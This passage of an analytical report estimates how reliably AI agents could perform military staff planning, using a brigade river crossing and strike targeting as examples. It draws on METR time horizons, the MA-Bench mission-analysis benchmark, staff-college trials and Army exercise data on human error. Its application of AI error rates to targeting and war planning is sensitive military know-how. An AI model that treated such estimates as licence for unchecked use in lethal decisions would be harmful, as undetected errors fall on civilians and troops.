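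The sample also has a selection effect because it includes only failed runs. An agent that noticed contrary evidence and corrected itself would often have succeeded, so seven out of 68 does not estimate how often agents use contrary evidence. Failed runs also tend to continue in loops after the error, which makes the error look earlier as a share of the run. Still, in many failures the agents clearly already had the information they needed. In the example of the brigade at the river, an agent might have a drone photograph of a tank on the supposedly impassable road but never compare it with the map.

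### Why the results differ

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on long agent tasks and leaves open whether any general theory can predict how reliably agents complete them. The experiments above do not provide such a theory, but three features of the tasks explain most of the disagreement between their results.

Visible feedback slows decay because it gives the agent a chance to correct itself. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a model kept a counter during a long computation, and experimenters secretly changed the value in its history by ten. Without outside help, the model continued from the wrong value in all 20 runs, up to a hundred steps later. When given an exact reminder of the true value, it corrected itself within two steps in all 20. The web services in Wan and colleagues' tests gave truthful error messages when a request failed,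 while a model solving a puzzle in its own text got no sign that a move was wrong. That difference alone could push the two studies' results in opposite directions.

The state of the task also has to be recoverable. An agent can replace a bad draft, but once it has sent a message or changed a shared database, it has altered something outside its own notes. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) separates the record of a mistake from its lasting effect in the environment. Deleting the record made agents do worse when the effect was still there, presumably because they no longer had any sign that something needed repair. Clearing an agent's context therefore calls for caution, even though it works well in the running-total task, because nothing outside the conversation has changed there.

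Grading only the end state makes decay look slower, because it misses errors in steps that turn out not to matter and errors the agent later fixes. Grading every step against one fixed sequence of answers, as Noorain and colleagues first did, makes decay look faster. The same agent could therefore appear to do better than multiplication predicts in one evaluation and worse in another.

### Which of these features staff work has

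Staff planning gives an agent little feedback on its most important judgments. A route-planning program will reject a road that does not exist, and a fuel calculation will show if a battalion will run out of fuel. But no such check catches the error when an agent marks a usable road as impassable. The brigade's war game will not reveal it either, because it relies on the same estimate. Most feedback on these judgments comes after the operation begins.

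The staff can easily undo its mistakes until it sends something out, but the brigade sends out its first two warning orders long before the plan is finished. Once the battalions have started moving on the second order, correcting the agent's copy of the estimate doesn't change their preparations. Correction is much more limited in the targeting cycle, because nobody can undo a strike.

The end state matters most in war too, and more than one plan can work. A wrong fuel figure for the southern crossing does no harm once the commander chooses the northern one. In this respect staff work resembles the linked web-service tasks, on which agents did better than predicted. But subordinate units act on the intermediate products. The engineers build the bridge from their own annex, and if the start time in it is wrong, the crossing may fail even though the base order is correct. So a larger share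 of the steps has to be right than in a test that grades mainly the last answer.

The theory from Guo and colleagues should fit some staff products better than others. It covers tasks in which a model has to track one exact state throughout, and excludes open-ended writing. A synchronization matrix is close to such a task, because times, locations and unit assignments have to stay exactly consistent from row to row. The commander's intent is closer to open-ended writing, since many wordings would do. On this evidence, an agent's accuracy should fall faster than the formula predicts if it keeps a large matrix in its own text, and it should do much better if it passes the timings to a scheduling program. None of these experiments used staff products, so this is an inference from other kinds of work.

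## How long is a staff planning process, measured as a task for an agent?

The plan for the river crossing counts as a task of roughly 12 to 60 hours, depending mainly on how much of the staff's parallel work is included. An agent from early 2026 could complete about half of the software tasks at the lower end of that range. But on real research work inside OpenAI, agents in late 2026 finished slightly less than half of the tasks that take people two to four hours.

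### How METR measures time horizons

Most published time horizons come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. The organization describes its method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. An agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

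log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, α reflects the agent's ability, and β sets how steeply p falls each time t doubles. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which p equals 50% and 80%. Both measure how difficult a task the agent can do rather than how long it runs, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

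*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about four minutes by this method. On its current task suite, METR puts GPT-5 at 3 hours 34 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take that number literally, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on five of those 31. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

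In November, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, though the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this task within a year. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR (2026) had also used rated conceptual arguments when it tested Opus 5.5 in September.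 When an intelligence officer decides which of several enemy plans is most likely, the work is closer to these tasks than to fixing a program.

### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

If the hazard rate were constant, an agent's 50% horizon would be 3.1 times its 80% horizon, but the measured ratio is much larger. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's original figures for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of almost 11. METR's first figures for Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours and 63 minutes, a ratio of almost 14, though METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements soon afterward. Even the falling hazard rate that Ord fitted in 2026 gives a ratio of less than 7.

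Differences between tasks can explain much of this. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes its estimate of the model's horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours can therefore do some kinds of two-hour task reliably and others hardly at all, and the 50% is an average over them.

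The 80% horizon is also hard to estimate precisely. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5 falls in that 2-to-30-minute range, where a slight change in an agent's scores can move its horizon by many minutes.

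The human completion times add more uncertainty. METR had no usable measurements for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The horizon for Opus 4.6 could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%.

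The growth rate is more robust, changing by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. *How to game the METR plot* objects that assuming a logistic curve almost automatically produces a steady trend. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticize the method in other ways, disagree. They regard the exponential growth as an empirical finding because the fitting doesn't use release dates.

### Horizons on real work

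METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, since they come with full instructions and a program can score the result. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. Horizons also vary between fields. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, although they were growing at a similar rate. An agent that reads roads off a map display could be at a similar disadvantage, which it would avoid by querying a terrain database.

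In November, OpenAI published figures on its own staff's use of agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). The agents finished 46% of the research tasks employees gave them that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Similarly, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its latest model, concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end, and that humans remain involved even where parts of the research are becoming automated.

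*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with the benchmark trend. Because METR has not measured every new model, Naam used an estimate based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That estimate put the 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours by September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure inside OpenAI and 177 times the figure inside Google. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

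The ratio of 133 overstates the gap because it compares the best model from any company with the models that OpenAI's staff were using. When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, which are still very large. Some of the remaining gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed. If the hazard rate is constant but one delegated task in ten is impossible, the measured 50% horizon falls by about 15% and the 80% horizon by almost half. If one task in five is impossible, there is no 80% horizon at all. Military staffs get such tasks too, for instance when a commander asks for a crossing that needs more boats than the brigade has. An agent that reports that such a task is impossible has responded correctly, and an evaluation should count that as a success.

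OpenAI's two figures provide another test of the half-life formula. If agents complete 46% of three-hour tasks, a constant hazard rate implies a 50% horizon of 2.7 hours and an 80% horizon of 52 minutes. Naam's comparison implies an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. A curve of METR's type through both points (46% at three hours and 80% at 12 minutes) gives a 50% horizon of about 2.3 hours. That is 11 times the 80% horizon, close to the ratio for Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks.

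Epoch AI, the research institute that publishes the index, tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six, including the two that lead the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A draft can be mostly right and still fail that standard, but a chief of staff would judge a mission analysis brief in much the same way.

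### How much work the river crossing takes

FM 5-0 divides the seven steps of the MDMP into roughly 45 sub-steps, well over a dozen of them in mission analysis. Working time is a better unit of length than the sub-step, because sub-steps vary too much in size. Issuing a warning order counts as one, as does the entire initial intelligence preparation.

Suppose the division's order reaches the brigade at 0600 on the first day, and the infantry are to cross 42 hours later, at midnight at the start of the third day. By the Army's usual rule, a headquarters takes one third of the time and leaves two thirds to its subordinate units, so the brigade staff has 14 hours, which the next table divides up. The hours and numbers of people are assumptions chosen to fit that limit, not measurements from an exercise. The last column shows the earliest hour each product could be ready if work on it started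 as soon as its inputs existed.

| Product | Built from | Hours | People | Staff-hours | Ready at hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of tasks and limits | Division order | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Map of roads and terrain | Division order, terrain data | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Enemy estimate | Map | 1.5 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Restated mission and evaluation criteria | Task list, enemy estimate | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 3.5 |
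| Northern and southern courses of action | Restated mission, enemy estimate | 2 | 12 | 24 | 5.5 |
| Fuel, boat and bridge calculations | Courses of action | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| War game and synchronization matrix | Courses of action, enemy estimate | 3 | 15 | 45 | 8.5 |
| Comparison and recommendation | Matrix, evaluation criteria | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 9 |
| Base order | Approved course of action, matrix | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
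| Annexes | Approved course of action, matrix, calculations | 1.5 | 16 | 24 | 10.5 |
| Check of annexes against base order | Base order, annexes | 1 | 6 | 6 | 11.5 |

The work adds up to 128 staff-hours, but the longest chain of products that have to follow one another takes only 11.5 hours:

map → enemy estimate → restated mission → courses of action → war game and matrix → comparison → annexes → final check

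The other 2.5 hours go to briefings and to waiting for the commander's decisions.

An extra hour spent on the map delays the whole order by an hour, while the fuel, boat and bridge calculations could take two and a half hours longer without delaying anything. A mistake in the map can also affect the most products, because nine of the other ten depend on it directly or indirectly. A mistake in the fuel calculation would affect only the annexes and the final check.

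### Which of these hours count

METR counts separate jobs as separate tasks, however many there are. In its example, someone who solves a thousand one-hour math problems has done a one-hour task a thousand times. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. The war game is similar, because what the enemy tanks do at 0400 depends on what the brigade did at 0300.

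Total staff-hours make the plan look much longer than it is, partly because they count a meeting once for every officer who attends. A three-hour war game with fifteen officers uses 45 staff-hours, but an agent would have to play the game only once. The same happens when two teams of six each spend two hours around a map working on courses of action. One officer doing all the work in the table alone, with each meeting counted once, would take about 61 hours.

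The longest chain of sequential work cannot take longer than the planning process, however many people are working. If a brigade staff finishes its plan in 14 hours, its longest chain is at most 14 hours, even if every figure in the table is wrong. A division that plans for several days can have a much longer chain, and a combatant command may spend months planning a campaign.

The 11.5-hour chain is the better guide to whether an agent can follow the reasoning from the map to the finished order. All 61 hours count when estimating the chance that the complete order contains no error, because the brigade needs both the engineer annex and the artillery annex to be correct, even though different people write them at the same time.

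The conversion also depends on experience. The people METR times have the skills for a task but know little about its background, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. But a brigade's officers already know their units, their commander and their own procedures. If a capable newcomer would need twice as long as they do, the chain is a 23-hour task on METR's scale, which is longer than METR considers it can measure reliably.

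### Targeting: short tasks in large numbers

A targeting decision involves far less work than a plan. The deliberate cycle for air operations usually takes about three days, but staffs begin a new one every day, and each cycle consists largely of separate judgments about individual targets.

Suppose a division gives an agent 100 proposed targets a day, and a trained analyst would need ten minutes to check the identity, location and surroundings of each. That is almost 17 hours of human work, more than the longest chain in the brigade's plan, but in METR's terms it is a ten-minute task done a hundred times. An error about one target does not usually affect the other 99, so the chance of a day without errors matters less than the number of errors. With N targets and an error rate of q per target, the expected number of errors is N × q. This holds even if one faulty database corrupts twenty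 targets at once, because clustering does not change the average.

A constant hazard rate with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, as for Opus 4.6, gives about one error a day. With the 2.7-hour horizon from OpenAI's internal work, it gives four. The flatter curve through both of OpenAI's figures gives 18 errors a day, because an agent with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes fails on nearly a fifth of ten-minute tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's curve is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which suggests taking the higher figure seriously. A ten-minute task may be almost as hard for agents as a half-hour one, so assuming a constant hazard rate may underestimate how often they fail on short tasks.

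An uncorrected error rate of 1% would mean 130 errors over the 13,000 targets of the Iran campaign, and a rate of 0.1% would mean 13. Horizons at 99% reliability matter most for targeting, but METR does not publish them, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

### A range for the river crossing

The table below applies each horizon to the brigade's plan. When tasks differ in difficulty, a constant hazard rate probably makes long tasks look harder than they are, so the second row uses a METR-style curve instead.

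| Horizon used | Chance of success on the longest chain (11.5 hours) | Chance of success on all the work (61 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal work, constant hazard rate | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| OpenAI's internal work, METR-type curve | 28% | 13% |
| Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks, constant hazard rate | 51% | 3% |
| Naam's benchmark estimate for September 2026, constant hazard rate | 91% | 60% |

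On a curve that flat, there are many tasks that the agent either nearly always completes or nearly always fails, and nobody has measured which kind a brigade plan is. The 13% in the second row therefore does not mean that an agent would write a flawless order for this crossing in one of every eight attempts. All four rows also assume that no officer corrects the agent along the way.

The length of the task depends most on whether parallel work counts, which changes the answer by a factor of about five. The chance of success depends far more on the choice of horizon. The 80% horizon is 12 minutes if staff work resembles the jobs that OpenAI's employees give to agents, and 26.7 hours if it resembles a benchmark. A program can check the fuel calculations and the timings in the matrix, so they are closer to the benchmark. The enemy estimate is closer to the employees' jobs, and it comes near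 the start of the chain.

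## How well do language models perform mission analysis?

Language models can draft a mission analysis quickly, but they leave out much of what experienced planners look for, especially judgments that aren't in any source document. In the most detailed public test, the best model got 62% of the graded items right. Nobody has graded a human staff on the same items, so the test doesn't show how models compare with people.

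### How MA-Bench works

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) tested twenty language models on mission analysis as the US Joint Planning Process defines it. Each of the ten scenarios is an invented crisis in a real place, such as an American operation to protect civilians in Cuba. The model receives a packet of ten to twelve documents, including an intelligence summary, lists of each side's units, legal annexes and the commander's initial guidance. The packets are deliberately incomplete, some reports are marked as unconfirmed, and some figures differ between sources.

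The model must use this material to write a brief of at most 3,000 words under twelve headings, including tasks, assumptions, risks and the restated mission. It gets everything in a single prompt, so the results apply to language models rather than agents.

The researchers graded the briefs against yes-or-no items rather than a single reference answer, because two good briefs can differ in almost every sentence. Experts wrote 1,257 items, between 74 and 170 for each scenario. Of these, 1,100 are requirements that a sound brief should meet, and 157 describe specific wrong moves, such as presenting a moderate-confidence assessment of who was behind an attack as confirmed. Each item is weighted by importance. The last column of the table pools results from the sixteen main models and leaves out four others, mostly smaller, that the researchers ran for comparison.

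| Importance | Weight | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +9 | 484 | Models met 57% |
| Important | +5 | 536 | Models met 38% |
| Slightly important | +2 | 80 | Models met 42% |
| Detrimental | −5 | 82 | Models made the wrong move 26% of the time |
| Critically detrimental | −9 | 75 | Models made the wrong move 28% of the time |

The weighted score is

S = (weight of requirements met − weight of wrong moves made) / (weight of all requirements)

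Suppose a scenario had only three requirements, weighted 9, 5 and 2, and one wrong move weighted 9. A brief that met the first two requirements and avoided the wrong move would score 14/16, or 0.88. A brief that met all three but made the wrong move would score 7/16, or 0.44. In practice, an unweighted count of correct items ranks the models in nearly the same order.

### How reliable the grading is

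A language model, GPT-5.6, graded all the briefs. This judge saw the items and the brief but not the packet. To check it, four planners with joint military education graded 190 of the same items. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Pairs of planners averaged only 0.43. The judge averaged 0.40 with the individual planners, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. On the 164 items where the planners had a majority, the judge agreed with the majority 78% of the time. The researchers chose the judge's prompt partly on these same items, which probably inflates that figure slightly.

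Despite their overall agreement, the judge and the planners differed on wrong moves. Among the 164 items, the judge was about as strict as the planners on requirements, failing 58% of them compared with 60% for the planners' majority. According to the recorded verdicts on the 42 wrong moves, the judge found the mistake 19 times and the planners only seven. The scoring may have confused the graders, because "passing" such an item means making the mistake, and the researchers later corrected thirteen items that they had worded the other way round. Either way, the counts of wrong moves are much less certain than the rates for requirements.

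A different judge, Claude Opus 5, also gave higher marks when it regraded ten models' briefs on six of the scenarios. Weighted scores rose by about 0.09 on average, but the order of the models barely changed.

### What the models got right and wrong

Muse Spark 1.3 did best, with 62% of items correct and a weighted score of 0.57. Grok 4.6 got 58%, Claude Opus 5 got 56%, and the weakest model, Gemma 4 31B, got 38%. These percentages include credit for each wrong move a brief avoided. On the requirements alone, Muse Spark met 59%. Ten scenarios are too few to rank models with close scores. The test did not include the newer Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

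The models met 58% of requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49% when they had to combine several facts, and 33% when they had to infer a judgment that appears in no document. Every one of the sixteen models showed the same pattern. The results also vary widely between parts of the brief:

| Part of the brief | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Required and prohibited actions | 72% |
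| Higher headquarters' mission and intent | 66% |
| Restated mission | 55% |
| Known facts | 49% |
| Operational environment and threat | 48% |
| Risk | 46% |
| Assumptions | 42% |
| Tasks | 42% |
| Forces and resources | 41% |
| Objectives and evaluation criteria | 39% |
| Decision points and areas to watch | 38% |
| Information the commander needs before deciding | 31% |

Models are much better at restating their orders than at working out what the commander must decide and what he or she must learn first. For the brigade at the river, the most valuable question in the bottom row would be whether tanks can use the road that the map marks as impassable. In the section on known facts, models made 44% of the wrong moves that the experts had listed, compared with 27% across all sections. A model could therefore state as fact that the road is impassable and never ask anyone to check.

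A keyword search of the judge's explanations classed 60% of the models' failures to meet a requirement as omissions, 8% as incomplete answers and less than 2% as incorrect or unsupported statements. It could not classify 28%. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues conclude that models mostly omit things and seldom get them wrong, but the design of the test makes that result likely. Each requirement describes something that should be in the brief, so the natural way to fail it is to leave that thing out. The judge also never sees the packet, so it cannot detect an invented figure unless a requirement covers it.

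The word limit also caused some of the omissions. Claude Opus 5 exceeded the 3,000-word limit in 27 of its 30 briefs, and the researchers cut off the excess before grading. Without the limit, its weighted score rose from 0.51 to 0.70, the best of the twenty models, and the average model gained about 0.10. But a commander does not want a brief three times as long, so choosing what to include is part of the job. The two lowest rows of the table were also the lowest among briefs that never reached the limit. Raising reasoning effort from low to high hardly helped. Across five models, it changed scores by at most 0.08 and did not always raise them.

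The judge counted an average of three to five wrong moves per brief, depending on the model, about two of them critical. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest, at 3.1, although four models had higher overall scores. A headquarters that worries more about false statements than about gaps might prefer it to Muse Spark. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter stopped nine of its 50 briefs in mid-sentence, including every brief on one of the ten scenarios.

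### A requirement that one brief missed

In the Cuban scenario, one table in the packet lists what each foreign partner is prepared to do. Britain has patrols in the Caribbean. Jamaica, the Dominican Republic, Colombia and Mexico can help with patrols and coordination, but are wary of refugees moving on to their countries. Trinidad and Tobago and the Bahamas are willing to take in Cubans temporarily, and the UN refugee agency would supervise. One requirement, weighted 5, was to name these governments and the agency.

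A brief by Claude Opus 5 cited that paragraph three times but never listed the partners. It referred to "willing regional partners" and assumed they would share the work of receiving refugees once terms were agreed. The judge failed the brief on this item, so it lost the five points but received no further penalty.

The scoring counts this as an omission, but it could easily lead to an error in the next step. The phrase groups countries that offered to take refugees with countries that are worried about receiving them. An officer who developed courses of action from the brief alone might send ships full of refugees to Jamaica. Checking the citations would not reveal the problem, because the cited paragraph exists and is about partners. Opus 5 named all seven governments in another of its three briefs for this scenario, so it was able to find the answer and fit it into 3,000 words.

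The same brief also did not explain how protecting civilians would weaken the Cuban regime, although it listed the regime's weaknesses in one section and called for the release of evidence of killings in another. A planner could probably infer the connection from those two sections, but could get the partners' names only from the packet.

### What the benchmark leaves open

MA-Bench's largest gap is that it has no briefs written by people, so it can't show whether 62% is better or worse than a typical staff would score. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain that a planning team would need a week or more to write one brief, and that they spent the experts' time on the requirements instead. No one has yet shown that planners who read whole briefs would prefer the ones with higher scores. The test also covers only one step of one country's joint procedure.

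Three of the four authors work at Scale AI, the lead company on Thunderforge. Low scores for other companies' models could benefit Scale indirectly, because they suggest that a headquarters needs what Scale sells, which is something more than a plain language model. The researchers have released the packets, items, briefs and verdicts, so outsiders can check the grading.

### Two students against a staff of fourteen

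*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes an experiment that the Army's Command and General Staff College ran with students. Fourteen carried out a mission analysis in the usual way, while two others produced one with agents they had built on Palantir's Vantage platform. The larger group took about five hours, or about 70 staff-hours. The pair took two hours, or four staff-hours, spending one hour setting up the agents and one generating the products.

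Weist and Kepley used four agents. The first read all the scenario documents and wrote the running estimates, tasks, assumptions and risks. The second read the base order and the intelligence annex and prepared the intelligence products. The third combined their output into a timeline, a problem statement and a mission statement. The last turned everything into a briefing without access to the original documents, so it could not find anything the earlier agents had missed. The briefing lacked risk assessments, an omission Weist and Kepley attribute to gaps in the agents' instructions.

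The agents' briefing was rated 60% equivalent to the students' briefing, or 90% when slides that relied on graphics were excluded. The intelligence section scored only 30% because its agent could describe maps and overlays but not draw them. The agents' problem and mission statements were clearer and more concise than the students'.

These percentages are informal, since the article describes only one trial and does not specify who scored it or what counted as a match. Equivalence also measures similarity to the students' work, not correctness, so the rating would go up if the agents and students misread the order in the same way. The agents ran on the equivalent of GPT-4.1, which is much older than the models in MA-Bench, so newer models might well do better, particularly with graphics.

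The 90% is consistent with the lower scores in MA-Bench. If students also meet only about half of an expert's requirements, a brief could closely resemble theirs and still miss a great deal. Deciding between this explanation and a real difference in difficulty would require human error rates on the same items.

### Later planning and the people who use it

*Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (Schroder, Raskin and colleagues, 2025), a Dakota State University study, examined the next stage, developing courses of action for a battalion. The team adapted Palantir's AIP platform to the task using field manuals and other military documents, then tested it on scenarios written by senior military professionals. The platform produced promising plans for some scenarios, but it also misinterpreted data, gave inconsistent results and handled graphics poorly. The inconsistency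 resembles the case of the Cuban partners, where the same model got a point right in one brief and missed it in another. A staff that generates only one draft will not see this variation.

The Air Force has reported much better results on a quicker task. According to Breaking Defense (2026), 97% of the courses of action that the best software produced in one Air Force experiment were viable, compared with 48% of those that people produced in about 19 minutes. But judging whether a course of action is viable is different from judging whether a staff has understood its mission.

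Two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 show how staff officers can react to a flawed draft. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report observing a team that used Donovan, a Scale AI product running GPT-4o, to plan a campaign in the Pacific. Donovan's first recommendation looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team built on it and noticed the flaw only after thirty minutes of play. Even then, one member defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

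In the other exercise, students had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Both they and Donovan overlooked Taiwan, which neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as a sign that generative AI cannot, by design, reach conclusions without precedent in its data. They call their evidence anecdotal, and a single exercise with a 2024 model is weak support for such a general claim. The models in MA-Bench also made a third of the inferences that experts wanted. The exercise is more useful as a warning about review, because the students could not use Donovan to catch their mistake when it had missed Taiwan too.

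### The claim of 36% faster planning

The claim that Thunderforge's agents speed up planning by 36% comes from a vendor, and no public report of the original test exists. Scale AI's sponsored page applies the figure to "strategic and operational planning time" and names no test. *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of an item in Breaking Defense, gives a narrower version in connection with the same Scale AI eBook: teams finished mission analysis 36% faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups, in independent testing by "a leading defense research organization". It does not name the organization or give the number of teams, the task or the measure of quality.

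The difference in wording matters. In the invented timetable for the river crossing, mission analysis takes the first 3.5 hours of an 11.5-hour chain. Doing it 36% faster would save about an hour and a quarter, or 11% of the whole chain. A saving of that size is plausible but small compared with the time saved at the staff college. We would still know little about errors, because work of equal average quality could include a few serious mistakes that the control groups did not make.

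### Why these scores do not fit the formula

The 62% figure does not fit the formula pⁿ, which is for necessary steps. An MA-Bench item is a point that graders look for in a finished brief, and a plan can succeed without many of these points. Applying the formula anyway would give a 0.3% chance of getting even twelve items right, making a complete and correct mission analysis practically impossible. The researchers define a critically important item as one whose absence "breaks the analysis", but the models missed 43% of such items, so nearly every brief in the test would be worthless if that were literally true. The formula also leaves out corrections, such as when an officer notices that the partners' names are missing and looks them up in the packet.

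A model that leaves out a topic will fail every item about it, and when failures cluster like this, pⁿ underestimates the chance of a perfect mark. Small grading errors add up instead of averaging out. If a judge wrongly failed 5% of correct items, a flawless brief with 100 requirements would have only a 0.6% chance of a perfect mark. The staff college's 90% is even less suitable as a value for p, because it measures how similar two briefings are and is not a probability.

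A usable estimate would start from the few judgments that later products depend on. For the river crossing, these might be whether the road can carry tanks, when the enemy reserve will arrive and how long the bridge takes to build. Evaluators would then count how often a model gets all of them right in the same brief, which doesn't require assuming that errors on different items are independent. MA-Bench's published verdicts cover every item for at least three briefs per model and scenario, so they can be used to make this count for its own scenarios. Someone with planning experience would first have to decide which items the later steps need.

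## How often do human staffs make errors?

Human staffs make errors so often that a flawless plan is the wrong standard for judging an agent. The best published data come from US Army exercises around 1990, in which observers judged about two thirds of division and corps plans unsatisfactory. These data are old, and they count faulty plans rather than faulty steps. A few experiments have compared people with machines directly, but their published results don't include error rates for a whole planning process.

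### What observers saw at training exercises

The Army runs exercises in which experienced observers follow a staff through its planning and a simulated battle. *Overview of Army Tactical Planning Performance Research* (Fallesen, 1993) reprints percentages that Army analysts compiled from these observations in 1992. The division and corps figures come from about 20 exercises.

| Fault | Units | Share |
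|---|---|---|
| Orders were technically incorrect | Divisions and corps | 78% |
| Unit wrongly predicted the outcome of the close battle | Divisions and corps | 75% |
| Unit did not issue correct fragmentary orders (short changes to an order in force) | Divisions and corps | 73% |
| Plan was unsatisfactory | Divisions and corps | 64% |
| Reconnaissance plan was uncoordinated and unfocused | Brigades and below | 73% |
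| Artillery and other fire support plan did not support the maneuver plan | Brigades and below | 70% |

The analysts gave no percentage for poor war games, but noted that staffs did not play them in enough detail and that intelligence officers rarely acted as an uncooperative enemy. In the brigade's war game at the river, an officer playing that role properly would send the enemy's tanks wherever they could do the most damage, and might ask whether the "impassable" road was really closed to them.

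If a plan was satisfactory only when all 45 sub-steps went right, the 36% rate of satisfactory plans implies that each sub-step succeeded 97.8% of the time. That is a rough figure at best, because a staff that skips the war game gets several sub-steps wrong at once. The percentages are also uncertain. With only 20 exercises, the margin of error on the 64% is about 20 percentage points either way. Observers are there to find faults, and the analysts did not publish their standard for judging a plan unsatisfactory or an order incorrect, so one wrong grid reference might have been enough for an order to count as incorrect.

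In an experiment by Fallesen and colleagues, fourteen small teams of trained staff officers compared ready-made courses of action for a division, one of which required a night river crossing against dug-in defenders. The teams failed to identify 78% of the facts that experts considered relevant, including the available bridging equipment and the enemy's second wave of forces. The teams that overlooked those two facts were the ones that chose the wrong course of action. Eight teams estimated equipment losses, and seven of them disagreed with the experts about which option was better.

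That 78% is hardly comparable to the MA-Bench result, where models missed roughly half of the requirements. The experts behind the 78% listed facts in a division problem, while those behind MA-Bench listed what a good joint brief should contain. The officers might have scored well on MA-Bench, or worse than any model.

### Skipping a step is not always an error

Observers also recorded how often staffs departed from the official procedure, but those departures are harder to interpret. In a survey after the 1991 Gulf War, 84% of commanders and staff officers called the Army's planning procedure adequate, yet only 6% said they had not abbreviated it. In one battalion exercise, planners made 26 of 27 decisions without the side-by-side comparison of several options that doctrine required.

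The shortcut of developing one option early, instead of comparing several, sometimes worked better. Fallesen describes experiments in which student officers solved a resource-allocation problem in groups. Their solutions improved when they had to pick a candidate early and develop it, but not when they were pushed to compare several options at once. The problem was not tactical, so the experiments are weak evidence on whether a brigade can safely skip its war game. Still, an evaluation that marks an agent down for every omitted sub-step would measure how closely the agent followed the manual as well as how good its plan was.

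Some omissions leave a gap in the plan. In one division exercise, 9 of 23 courses of action were incomplete. They most often lacked an assessment of whether the mission would succeed or how the enemy would react.

### Whether staffs have improved

Later reports describe similar faults but rarely count them. *Battalion-Level Command and Control at the National Training Center* (Grossman, 1994) found that battalion staffs had difficulty producing adequate plans. *Company Performance at the National Training Center* (Hallmark and Crowley, 1997) concluded that companies, the next level down, handled basic planning adequately but not complex planning, and that they planned better than they executed.

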